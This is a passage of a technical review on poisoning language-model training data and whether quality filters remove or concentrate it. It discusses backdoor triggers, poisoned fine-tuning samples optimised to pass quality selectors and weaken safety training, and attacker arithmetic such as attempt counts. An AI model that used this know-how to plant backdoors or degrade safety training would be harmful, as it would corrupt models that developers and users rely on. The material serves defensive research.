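OpenAI used a softer rule for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. They set the distribution's parameter α to 9. With the version they used, which starts at zero, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. A document with score *s* therefore survives with probability

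(2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

GPT-3's rule keeps about 0.2% of pages that score 0, 2.6% of those that score 0.5, 42% of those that score 0.9 and all of those that score 1. Raising a page's score from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes it 16 times as likely to be kept, whereas under a hard cutoff the increase would matter only if the threshold lay between the two scores. Since even a page that scores 0 has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, an attacker with thousands of such pages would expect to get a few in.

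Upsampling, as in Olmo 3, repeats high-scoring documents. The three rules differ in how the expected number of times a document appears depends on its score. With a hard cut, this number jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. With GPT-3's rule, it rises smoothly from 0.002 to 1, and with upsampling it can exceed 1. Under upsampling, a poisoned document that has already passed the threshold therefore appears more often whenever a higher score moves it into a group with more repeats.

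Some documents are repeated for reasons unrelated to their quality score. *Gaperon* took its English web text from TxT360, a collection whose developers removed near-copies across 99 Common Crawl snapshots, deleting 80% of the data. To make up for the lost material, they proposed "rehydration", which repeats each document in proportion to its original number of copies. Both the Gaperon developers and Messmer and colleagues adopted the idea. It could help an attacker who publishes the same text on many sites, because deduplication would reduce the copies to one and rehydration would then restore some of the lost weight. Neither team tested this with poisoned text.

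### The poison's share after filtering

Let *p* be the poison's share of the documents before filtering, *a* the survival rate of poisoned documents and *k* the survival rate of ordinary ones. Training repeats each surviving poisoned document *r* times on average, and each surviving ordinary document *R* times. The poison's share afterwards is

*par* / (*par* + (1 − *p*)*kR*).

If *p* is small, the poison adds almost nothing to the denominator, and 1 − *p* is close to 1. The share is then approximately

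*p* × (*a* / *k*) × *m*,

where *m* = *r* / *R* is the poison's repetition relative to ordinary text. The middle term is the enrichment ratio. Filtering raises the poison's share if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Upsampling raises the share further if the poison scores better than the average document that was kept.

Since *a* can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1/*k*. A filter that keeps 10% of ordinary text can multiply the poison's share by at most 10, and one that keeps 65%, like the Danish filter, by at most about 1.5. A stricter filter is harder to pass but gives more weight to what passes. If a poisoned page scores in the top 5%, keeping the top 10% of pages instead of the top 20% doubles its share. If it scores between the top 10% and the top 20%, the same change removes it.

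The ratios for successive steps multiply only if each step's survival rates are measured on documents that passed the previous steps. A classifier's high ratio on unfiltered poison may not apply in the full pipeline, because an earlier rule may already have removed the poison that the classifier would have scored highly.

The ratio in the formula also depends on which text counts as ordinary. Someone who wants a model to recommend a printer competes mainly with other pages about printers. If the honest pages are professional reviews in the same style as the poison, a classifier that ignores truth will keep both at about the same rate, and the ratio will be close to 1. If they are mostly casual forum posts, the classifier could keep the poison at a much higher rate, and the ratio would be well above 1.

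This could weaken the protection that accurate pages provide. In Mohri and colleagues' search for pages related to astronomy questions, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by about 14 to 1. A filter that kept the contradicting pages at four times the rate of the supporting ones would reduce this ratio to about 3.5 to 1. The factor of four is only illustrative, because nobody has measured such a difference for pages on the same subject.

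### The ratios for Poison Fountain

Zhang and colleagues found that DataComp-LM's classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text. It accepted 11.2% of ordinary English pages, so the ratio for this real poison is 42.6 / 11.2, or 3.8. If the poison made up 0.01% of English pages, it would make up about 0.04% of the pages the classifier kept. A filter that keeps 11.2% of pages would reach the maximum ratio, 8.9, if it accepted all the poison.

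The ratio of 3.8 is only approximate. The researchers' sample of unfiltered Common Crawl contained 1,904 pages, of which 28.1%, about 535, were in English. If the 11.2% pass rate was measured on these English pages, only about 60 passed. In that case, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be between about 3 and 5.

For the complete FineWeb and C4 pipelines, neither of which includes a quality classifier, the result depends mostly on the baseline:

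| Ordinary text used for comparison | Ratio, FineWeb | Ratio, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents already in FineWeb | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| All unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| English pages, assuming that no others survive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pages that passed the pipeline's language identification | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The first row is misleading because documents in FineWeb have already passed a similar pipeline. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected unfiltered pages from six crawls in 2026. The third row corrects for language by dividing the survival rate of all unfiltered pages by 0.281. For FineWeb, this gives a survival rate of 31% for English pages (8.7% / 0.281) and a ratio of about 0.4 (13.0 / 31). The fourth row uses the researchers' own rates for pages that passed language identification. The two methods give slightly different ratios for C4, but both are close to 1.

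The second and third rows are consistent. Poison Fountain's text is in English, so its share of English pages is 3.6 times its share of all pages, and multiplying that larger share by the smaller ratio gives the same result. The ratios of 1.5 and 3.3 are correct for the web as a whole, but they come from removing other languages, which raises the share of any English text.

DataComp-LM's complete pipeline kept only about one poisoned document and three or four unfiltered pages, too few to show whether the pipeline raises or lowers the poison's share.

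The ratio can also be low for the whole web but higher for a particular subject. FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain texts written as technical documentation, but only 0.3% of real documentation. That makes the ratio about 5 for documentation, compared with 0.4 for English pages overall. The 0.3% is only about six of 2,000 documents, so the figure of 5 is very rough. Still, it shows that a pipeline can discard most of the poison on a subject and an even larger share of the honest text.

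### Share and number

The poison's share can rise while the number of poisoned documents falls. Take a pool of 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are poisoned, and a filter that keeps 40% of the poison and 10% of the rest:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 million | about 10 million |
| Poisoned documents | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Poison's share | 0.01% | 0.04% |
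| Poisoned documents seen in one pass over everything | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Poisoned documents seen in a run of 5 million documents | 500 | 2,000 |

If the harm depends on the poison's share of the training data, then *a*, *k* and *m* all matter, and the filter in this example has increased the harm. If the harm depends on the number of poisoned documents, and the developer trains once on everything that survives, then only *a* matters, because the survival rate of ordinary text doesn't affect that number. In that case, the filter has reduced the harm.

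Upsampling can reverse that benefit. Suppose training uses each poisoned document four times and the average surviving document twice. The poison then appears 16,000 times in one pass, more often than in the unfiltered pool, and its share is 0.08%. Those appearances come from only 4,000 different documents, and training on one document four times may not have the same effect as training on four different ones.

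The last row of the table covers a developer who can train on only a fixed amount of text. Without a filter, the training run includes a twentieth of the pool, with 500 poisoned documents. With the filter, it includes half of a much smaller dataset, with 2,000 poisoned documents. The ratio therefore affects the number of poisoned documents as well as their share. This case is realistic for English. *Gaperon* had far more English text than it could use for training, so it started with the documents its classifier labelled high quality.

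When there isn't much text, training can repeat the documents that pass the filter. Messmer and colleagues trained some models on 119 billion tokens, but for several languages the filtered data held only about 70 billion, so the average document appeared about 1.7 times. A stricter cut would have repeated the remaining documents more often, including any poisoned ones that passed.

The inclusion formula from Graf and colleagues estimates the number of poisoned documents in the training data, not their share of it. Its last factor is the survival rate of the poison, and it omits the survival rate of ordinary text. Their figure of about 190,000 attempts for 250 poisoned documents would therefore stay the same if the pipeline kept twice as much ordinary text. It would double if the developer then trained on a random half of the filtered text.

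For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents may matter most, while for belief manipulation it may be the poison's share of the text on its subject. Hardly any honest documents contain a backdoor's trigger, but a false claim about a river competes with every page that gives the correct answer.

### Benchmark questions hidden in web text

No one knows how much poison the published datasets contain, so researchers can't directly measure how filtering has changed its share. They could instead study leaked benchmark questions, which are fluent, have a recognisable form, and can be found by searching for the originals. Since most of these questions are accurate, researchers could use them to test whether a filter favours a form, but not how it treats false text.

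*Gaperon* used 35 such questions in its ranking test. Fifteen came from MMLU and covered subjects from anatomy to computer security, 10 came from GSM8K, and 10 came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each became a separate document with the question, any answer choices and a worked solution. The test mixed these with 99,965 documents from FineWeb, and four quality classifiers ranked all 100,000.

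DataComp-LM's classifier put all 25 questions from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank benchmark questions high, though less consistently. The Gaperon developers' classifier did not rank them noticeably higher. The fourth classifier, a fastText model, helped filter the data for the first OLMo models.

If a developer kept only the top 5% of documents as ranked by DataComp-LM's classifier, all 25 questions would survive along with 5% of the other documents. The enrichment ratio would be 1 / 0.05, or 20, the highest possible for that cut. With DataComp-LM's usual 10% cut, the ratio would be 10. *Gaperon* gives the figure of 20 as an estimate of how much more often a leaked question would appear in a batch of training text. Gaperon's developers calculated it from the ranking, not by filtering a contaminated web dataset and counting what remained.

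The differences between classifiers are consistent with how they were trained. Solved exam questions resemble DataComp-LM's reference set, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to favor text that would be useful in teaching. The Gaperon developers had their teacher model judge text on accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience, and none of these criteria rewards a question-and-answer format. Not all quality classifiers therefore favor this format, and a developer can choose one that doesn't.

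That choice may have a drawback. *Gaperon* reports that classifiers that ranked benchmark questions higher generally also selected text that trained better models for a given amount of data. The Gaperon models wrote fluently but scored poorly on benchmarks. Leaked benchmark questions could explain part of the other classifiers' advantage, and so could a real benefit from training on explanatory text.

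### Counts in real datasets

If filters concentrate benchmark questions in practice, filtered datasets should contain a higher proportion of them than the unfiltered text. Messmer and colleagues compared the same web data before and after filtering. Their test should have favoured a large effect, because their classifier's examples of good text included MMLU and other exam questions. They counted a document as contaminated if it shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark they used.

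Filtering raised the share of contaminated English documents from 0.16% to 0.19%, a factor of about 1.2. Since the filter kept 10% of all documents, it must have kept about 12% of the contaminated ones. In French, the share was 0.14% both before and after filtering. If the classifier had ranked every contaminated document in the top 10%, both shares would have risen tenfold.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared FineWeb pages from opposite ends of FineWeb-Edu's scale. Pages scoring 4 or 5 contained 841 contaminated documents per billion tokens, and pages scoring 0 or 1 contained 814. About 285 of these in each group, a little over a third, matched a revised version of MMLU, so the classifier's preference for educational text did not lead to more MMLU matches.

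This comparison has two weaknesses. A run of only ten matching words was enough to mark a document, and such a run can appear in pages without an exam question. The rate is also per billion tokens. If high-scoring pages are longer, a billion tokens contains fewer of them, so equal rates would mean that a larger share of them is contaminated.

Other results fit the idea of concentration better. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four datasets for 13-word matches with benchmark items. For three of the datasets, the table gives the share of items with at least one match.

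| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DataComp-LM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.39% | 0.64% | 0.37% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 4.91% | 0.64% | 0.25% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 11.25% | 3.07% | 3.14% |

FineWeb-Edu contained nearly four times as many MMLU items and about 20 times as many SciQ items as C4, which has no quality classifier. But FineWeb-Edu was not filtered from C4, and the two differ in age, rules and probably document length, any of which could affect the counts. For the other nine benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found under 0.3% of the items in every dataset. DataComp-LM's classifier had the strongest preference for benchmark questions in the Gaperon test, yet its dataset contained fewer than half as many MMLU items as FineWeb-Edu.

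Larger searches have produced more dramatic results, but these results are harder to interpret. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index of 46 terabytes of web text and other training data. They called a benchmark question "dirty" if at least 80% of its overlapping 50-character pieces appeared somewhere in a dataset. Of the MMLU questions they checked, 27.7% were dirty in DataComp-LM's dataset, compared with 13.5% in an unfiltered Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025.

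The classifier alone cannot have caused this difference. A filter only removes documents, so any question in the filtered dataset was already in the source pool. Xu and colleagues point instead to size and age, since DataComp-LM's dataset is nearly twice as large as the snapshot and draws on about a decade of crawls. For GSM8K, the order was reversed, with 0.2% in DataComp-LM's dataset and 5.5% in the snapshot.

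Snapshots also vary too much for any one to serve as a baseline. The share of dirty questions from SQuAD, a reading test, was 2.7% in the January snapshot and 33.0% in the next one checked. One or two websites with a complete copy of a benchmark could produce such a jump.

The same problem affects a comparison in *Gaperon* between the training data of two generations of OLMo models. *Gaperon* reports exact matches for 1% of MMLU's questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's. It suggests that DataComp-LM's classifier, which filtered much of the newer data, contributed to the increase. A classifier that favours exam questions would leave more of them in a dataset of a fixed size. However, the datasets also differ in their sources, and some matches are false positives, because a few MMLU questions are as generic as "Which of the following statements is true?"

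One result from Xu and colleagues does fit a preference for solved questions. They had a language model examine the matches, and it found the question with its correct answer in the benchmark's own format in 82.6% of those from DataComp-LM's dataset and 58% of those from the January snapshot. The answer was missing in 10.9% and 30.2%, respectively. A classifier trained on questions with answers would tend to produce this difference by removing pages that have only questions. But the two datasets also cover different years, so the difference could have arisen without the classifier.

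### Vocabulary

A filter can also concentrate text that merely resembles a benchmark. Kim and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy between word frequencies. If *Q*(*w*) is the frequency of word *w* in a benchmark and *P*(*w*) its frequency in a training dataset, the measure is

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

summed over the benchmark's vocabulary. The value is low when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the dataset.

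Among three large datasets, FineWeb-Edu was the closest to four benchmarks that test science and general knowledge. DataComp-LM's dataset was the closest to two that ask about everyday situations. C4 was the closest to the remaining two, HellaSwag and PIQA, which also involve everyday activities. These differences suggest that quality filters give more weight to some kinds of language and less to others. The differences can't come mainly from leaked questions, since most of the benchmarks had hardly any matches in the datasets.

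Kim and colleagues then made their own selection from the same source, keeping the 20% of documents whose vocabulary best matched seven chosen benchmarks. They trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. With FineWeb-Edu as the source, average accuracy on the seven benchmarks was 61.9%, compared with 59.1% for a random selection. On four other benchmarks, it was 43.4% compared with 42.6%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. So a selection rule can increase the weight of a particular kind of text enough to change what a model does well. However, the researchers aimed their rule directly at the benchmarks, which a general quality classifier does not do.

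### Standalone pages and embedded text

The Gaperon test implies a ratio of up to 20, while the best before-and-after comparison gives 1.2. Part of the difference comes from comparing different classifiers, since no one has counted leaked questions before and after DataComp-LM's own filter. Another part probably comes from where the questions appear. In the Gaperon test, each question was a whole document, so its form determined the score. On the web, a leaked question may share a page with other material. Messmer and colleagues gave their classifier only the first 512 tokens of each page, so a question further down had no effect on the score, but their search for contamination would still have found it.

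Poisoned text can also take up part of a page or all of it. A poisoned comment under someone else's article is like a leaked question in the middle of a long page, while whole pages published by an attacker are closer to the conditions of the Gaperon test. Poison Fountain also produces whole documents, and its ratio of 3.8 with DataComp-LM's classifier suggests that a favoured format can increase the share of false text as well as the share of exam questions.

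There is therefore good evidence that some classifiers increase the share of standalone documents written in a style they score highly, and that anyone can imitate such a style. There is much weaker evidence that complete pipelines have substantially increased that share in published datasets.

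## Tests with poison written to pass the filter

Nobody wrote Poison Fountain's articles or the leaked exam questions to score well on a classifier. An attacker may be more likely to get text past a filter by scoring drafts on a published classifier and revising them to raise the score. The result is filter-aware poison, and only a handful of studies have tested anything like it on a filter.

### What an adversarial test requires

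A useful test needs an attacker who can revise the poisoned text after seeing the filter's scores, or at least after learning which drafts pass. Zhang and colleagues used Poison Fountain's output unchanged, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* involved no poison, so neither meets this requirement.

The test also has to measure what fraction of a known number of poisoned pages pass the filter. A single page that passes proves little, because almost any filter lets something through.

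The survival rate of poisoned text is hard to interpret without the rate for clean text. DataComp-LM's pipeline removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed nearly all ordinary web pages. Measurements of harm need a baseline too, because training on clean text can change a model's behaviour. The best baseline is a model trained on clean text that went through the same filter.

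Finally, the text that survives must still do harm. Revising a poisoned document to suit a filter can ruin its effect, so survival rates alone can overstate an attack's success. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports two examples from tests of a filter for collections of images and captions, against an attacker who knows how the filter works. For one attack, altering both the images and the wording cut the share of poison that the filter caught to 1%, but the altered poison succeeded only 8.07% of the time even with no filter, compared with 87.40% for the original. For the other, rewording cut detection to 12.67% but raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to only 16.49%.

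### A classifier that rejected every poison

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner adds crafted passages to the data, and a model trained on them learns to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appears in the dataset. A computer search produced the passages without regard to readability, and the paper's example is a string of unrelated words and word fragments.

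The researchers ran one of NVIDIA's published quality classifiers, based on DeBERTa (a relative of BERT), on the poisoned dataset. It labelled every crafted passage as low quality. Models trained on the unfiltered data did learn the secret, so the classifier would have removed poison that worked.

However, the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a determined attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the passages natural, and they acknowledge that further work could make them harder to detect. They also do not say how many passages the classifier scored, though they made 64 for each secret in their main experiments. If the classifier scored 64 and rejected them all, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 5%, which might be enough for an attacker with thousands of attempts.

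The paper also gives no figure for how the rest of the dataset scored, so there is no clean baseline. Most of it would probably have scored well, because it came from FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbooks.

Bouaziz and colleagues suggest a perplexity filter as a second defence and report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the passages. This is puzzling because such a low value normally means that text is very easy to predict, and the passages are strings of word fragments, which are not. The figure may be a natural logarithm, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400.

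An earlier filter also succeeded because the poison had a visible flaw. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attack on the instructions and answers used to train chatbots. The attacker writes each answer as if the question had come with an extra instruction, such as to speak badly of Joe Biden, but leaves that instruction out of the training data. The answers therefore fit their questions poorly. A filter that used ChatGPT to rate the quality of the samples removed most of the poison in most settings. In several of them, including the one about Biden, the model trained on the filtered data behaved much like one trained without poison.

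This test includes a clean baseline and measures harm after filtering. But the defence relies on the mismatch between question and answer, which an attacker who expected the filter would try to hide.

### Comments revised with feedback

Graf and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write poisoned comments for simulated web pages and to revise them over several rounds, based on what had previously survived the pipeline. Some comments made false claims about subjects such as science or medicine, and others defamed public figures. A third group was meant to confuse a future model about its identity, for example by claiming to be ChatGPT. The survival rate did not rise significantly over the rounds.

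The likely reason is that the result depends largely on the surrounding page. A short comment barely changes a page's fastText score and has no more effect on most of the other filters. For example, adding a few English sentences to a Spanish article will not get it through a filter for English.

Only 7.2% of pages with their natural comments survived, compared with 5.5% of pages with poison, which suggests that revising the poison could not have helped much. If revision made the poison as acceptable as the comments it replaced, survival would rise by a factor of 1.3. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would need about 140,000 attempts instead of 190,000.

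The very low quality threshold probably also contributed. The page with the comment about gravity in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic, so better wording could hardly have improved its chance of passing. A stricter filter would give the attacker more reason to try to raise the score, but a comment could still change the outcome only for pages already close to the threshold.

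The test includes an attacker who knows the filter, and the natural comments provide a rough baseline. Its evidence on the survival rate is weak because Graf and colleagues show the rates for each round only in a chart, and a result that is not significant can hide a modest improvement. The evidence of harm is also weak because they trained no models on the revised comments and relied on a separate experiment, in which they mixed other poisoned text directly into the training data.

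These tests don't show how much more an attacker could achieve with full knowledge of a published pipeline, but choosing the right pages would probably help more than rewriting the comment.

### Selection of fine-tuning data

The strongest result for an attacker concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Developers often score fine-tuning samples for quality and keep only the best. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether this selection removes poison that weakens a chatbot's safety training so that it complies with harmful requests.

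The researchers first tried several quality selectors on two sets of openly harmful samples. Stricter selection generally removed more of them, but some remained even when the selector discarded most of the data. In one case the harmful share of the dataset rose, because the selector removed a larger share of the clean samples than of the harmful ones.

For the main experiments, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned samples with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. They then used a selector called DataMan to discard between 0% and 90% of the mixture, and fine-tuned a chatbot on the rest. Some of the poison was openly harmful. Other samples looked harmless but came from earlier methods for finding ordinary data that weakens safety training. The researchers also optimised two sets of samples to score well with DataMan while doing harm. One set started from harmless-looking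 samples and the other from harmful ones.

They gave each fine-tuned chatbot 330 harmful requests and had a language model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B-Chat, which scored 1.13 before fine-tuning.

| Poison in the mixture | Retained when 10% of data is discarded | Retained at 50% | Retained at 90% | Harm score, nothing discarded | Harm score at 90% |
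|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| Openly harmful | 30% | 6% | 0% | 4.42 | 1.87 |
| Harmless-looking, first method | 95% | 88% | 32% | 2.35 | 1.89 |
| Harmless-looking, second method | 98% | 83% | 39% | 2.51 | 2.05 |
| Optimised, from harmless samples | 100% | 98% | 85% | 2.23 | 2.20 |
| Optimised, from harmful samples | 100% | 100% | 91% | 2.55 | 3.30 |

DataMan caught most of the openly harmful text, putting 70 of the 100 samples in the lowest-scoring tenth of the mixture. But the 30 that remained were enough to produce a harm score of 3.92, so removing only that tenth did not make the data safe.

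The filter was much worse at removing the harmless-looking samples, and kept more than 80% of them even when it discarded half the data. However, these samples did little measurable harm when mixed with clean data. When the filter discarded 90% of the data, it removed all the openly harmful poison from the mixture that had contained it, so that model and the one in the first row both trained only on clean text. Their scores still differed by 0.22. The models trained on a mixture of clean data and harmless-looking poison scored at most 0.18 higher than the worse of these two. The harmless-looking samples did clear harm only when the chatbot trained on nothing else, with scores of 3.08 and 3.46.

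Most of the samples optimised from harmful text passed the filter, and they made the chatbots more harmful. When DataMan discarded 90% of the data, it kept 91% or 92% of these samples, depending on which of three chatbots they targeted. After fine-tuning on the selected data, the chatbots had harm scores of 3.30, 4.01 and 3.43, compared with 1.65, 1.73 and 1.69 for models fine-tuned on clean data after the same selection.

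A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because about 91% of the samples aimed at Llama2-7B-Chat had the highest possible quality score. To remove them, a developer would also have had to remove the best clean samples.

The selector greatly increased the poison's share of the data. If it kept 200 of the 2,000 samples and 91 of those were poisoned, the share rose from 5% to 45.5%. It would have kept 91% of the poisoned samples and only 5.7% of the clean ones (109 of 1,900), an enrichment ratio of about 16.

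For Llama2-7B-Chat, this seems to have made weak poison strong. With nothing discarded, the samples optimised from harmful text raised the harm score only from 2.25 to 2.55, far less than openly harmful samples did. Making them acceptable to the selector had apparently removed much of their effect. After selection removed most of the clean data, the harm score was 3.30. The other two chatbots already scored 3.94 and 3.42 with nothing discarded, and selection hardly changed their scores.

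An attacker may not need to know which selector a developer uses. Li and colleagues optimised poisoned samples for DataMan, then ran them through two other selectors, QuRater and DEITA. Both kept many more of these samples than of the unoptimised poison, and the samples they kept still did harm.

This study meets all four requirements, but its main experiments left out content moderation, which many developers use alongside quality selection. A moderation filter might catch some of the optimised samples, although Li and colleagues report that optimisation made them look less openly harmful.

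### Why the results differ

In the comment experiment, the attacker controlled only a few dozen words of someone else's page, while in the fine-tuning experiment the attacker wrote everything that the selector scored. Someone who publishes whole web pages has similar control, so the failed attempt to improve comments is not good evidence that a classifier would stop such pages. The passages in *Winter Soldier* were also whole texts, but nobody had written them to be readable or to score well.

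A web page also has to pass several kinds of filter, and a change that helps it pass one may not help with the others. When Zhang and colleagues changed one layout feature of their nonsense pages, the share that survived DataComp-LM's pipeline rose from 0% to 4.4%, but the share that survived FineWeb's fell from 91.9% to 0.3%. An attacker who doesn't know which pipeline a developer uses could therefore revise a page and make it less likely to survive. The selectors in the fine-tuning study all rate quality in some form, which may be why the optimised samples did well with each of them.

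The survival results from fine-tuning are probably more relevant to pretraining than the harm scores. DataMan's developers built it for pretraining data, and it scores text in much the same way as the teacher models behind other quality classifiers. An attacker could plausibly optimise a web page for such a score, but the page would also have to get through crawling, extraction and the heuristic filters, which the fine-tuning samples skipped.

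The harm scores come from a tiny dataset in which nearly half of the selected text was poisoned. An attacker would have to get almost 600 billion tokens into FineWeb-Edu to poison the same share of it. The chatbots were also easy to damage, because fine-tuning weakened their existing safety training even when the data were clean. Poison in pretraining data has to keep its effect through all later training, including safety training.

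### Other tests and developers' own checks

Other recent tests also concern data that people contribute or generate for training, rather than web pages. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison hidden among samples from outside contributors. A language model that judged each sample's quality and safety mostly failed to find the poison, as did three programs designed to detect unusual text. Most configurations detected none, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

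Some tests in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) favour the defender by telling a language model exactly how the attack works and what it targets before it looks for poison. The model can also compare many samples, whereas a quality classifier scores each document separately. According to the paper's subtitle, data poisoning can survive such defences.

A search found no test of a pretraining quality classifier that meets all four requirements, and no report from a developer that had tried to get poisoned text past its own filter. Developers may run such tests privately, and those that keep a classifier secret have good reason not to publish its weaknesses.

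The checks that developers describe mostly use ordinary documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares two in-house classifiers with DataComp-LM's and FineWeb-Edu's. In one check, a language model ranked about 100 documents by repeatedly choosing the better of two, and the developers measured how closely each classifier matched the ranking. Both in-house classifiers beat the published ones on this and two other evaluations.

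*Gaperon* came closest to an adversarial test by planting benchmark questions among web pages, but the questions were not poison and nobody had adapted them to a classifier. The models' training data also contained 51,200 samples of harmless poison, in which a sequence of three Latin words makes the text switch from English to French or German. The paper reports no test of whether its classifier would have kept these samples. Language identification might have removed some of them before the classifier scored them, because each sample changes language partway through.

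## Whether poison that passes the filter still changes the model

The studies of web filters described so far measure how much poisoned text gets through to the finished dataset, but not how it affects a model trained on that dataset. Other studies add poison to a finished dataset and train a model on the result. The two groups mostly use different texts, so a high survival rate in one study and a strong effect on the model in another may come from different kinds of document.

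### Poison added after the filters

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models more clean text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

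Each poisoned document opens with ordinary text from a public dataset and continues with the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues added these documents to the training data without running a quality filter on them, and mention filtering only as a defence for future work to explore. For 250 documents to pass a filter, an attacker would need to get 2,500 to it if it kept 10%, and 25,000 if it kept 1%, but nobody seems to have measured what share of them a filter would keep. The closest evidence is the test in *Winter Soldier*, where NVIDIA's classifier rejected every passage made of unrelated words and word fragments.

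The poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used also never went through a quality filter, but it took a different form. They wrote it as chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots, and inserted it at random positions in 100 billion tokens of training text. They then turned the models into assistants in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and the second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

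With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both steps. Some models answered with gibberish almost every time the trigger appeared. The attack that made models repeat their instructions and the one that biased them towards a chosen product or false fact also lasted. The jailbreak attack did not make the models less safe, apparently because they had never learned to give coherent harmful answers.

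Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that their false claims and repeated instructions would probably pass most filters, because both are in English and lack the stray formatting that filters screen for. They think a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish, but they tested none of these predictions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later ran three published attacks through curation filters, but did not include the false claims or the repeated instructions.

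The results for very small amounts of poison come from gibberish, the text that a filter is most likely to remove. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried only the gibberish attack at these low rates, and it still worked at 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million. Their evidence on fluent falsehoods comes from models trained on a hundred times as much poison.

It is also uncertain how long the backdoors in the 250-document study would last, because Souly and colleagues did not put those models through realistic post-training. In a side experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and a short round of fine-tuning then reduced the switching almost to zero. However, the fine-tuning examples were German questions with English answers, chosen to counteract that particular backdoor, and a developer who didn't know about it would have no reason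 to choose them.

Developers of large models could run a better test. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data and check the model for them after all training is finished. A developer who planted them before filtering could use the same run to measure how many passed the filter.

### Brand preferences in three formats

Graf and colleagues came closer to studying the two questions together, because they measured whether inserted comments survived filtering and also trained models on similar text. But instead of training on the comments that had survived, they mixed separate poison into already filtered web text from Dolma 3, at fixed rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens.

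The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one name in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen name for a reason such as comfort or safety. They used 40 of the questions for training and kept 20 for testing.

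The same kind of content came in three formats: a transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant", a version with "Q" and "A", and a version with no labels. The test measured how often a model gave the attacker's version of an answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

Before instruction tuning, the format made little difference. At the highest poison rate, the preference for the favoured name was 17 to 21 percentage points higher than in a clean model of the same size, across all formats and model sizes. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the difference was 19.0 points with the transcript, 19.3 with "Q" and "A", and 18.2 without labels.

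The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. The table shows how much of the preference remained, in percentage points above a clean model fine-tuned the same way.

| Parameters | User/Assistant transcript | Q and A | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
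| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Most of the effect disappeared, and the larger models lost more of it. With the transcript format, the smallest model kept about 40% of its added preference and the largest about 14%.

The poison rates are high for an attacker who relies on comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate, 0.001%, amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At the estimated inclusion rate of 0.13% of crawled pages, an attacker would need about 8 million attempts to reach the lowest poison rate and about 800 million to reach the highest.

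The poison was also very repetitive. Forty texts of about 50 tokens total only about 2,000 tokens, so at the highest rate each must have appeared some 26,000 times in the largest model's training data. Deduplication would remove most of those copies if they were separate pages, but might not if they were comments under different articles.

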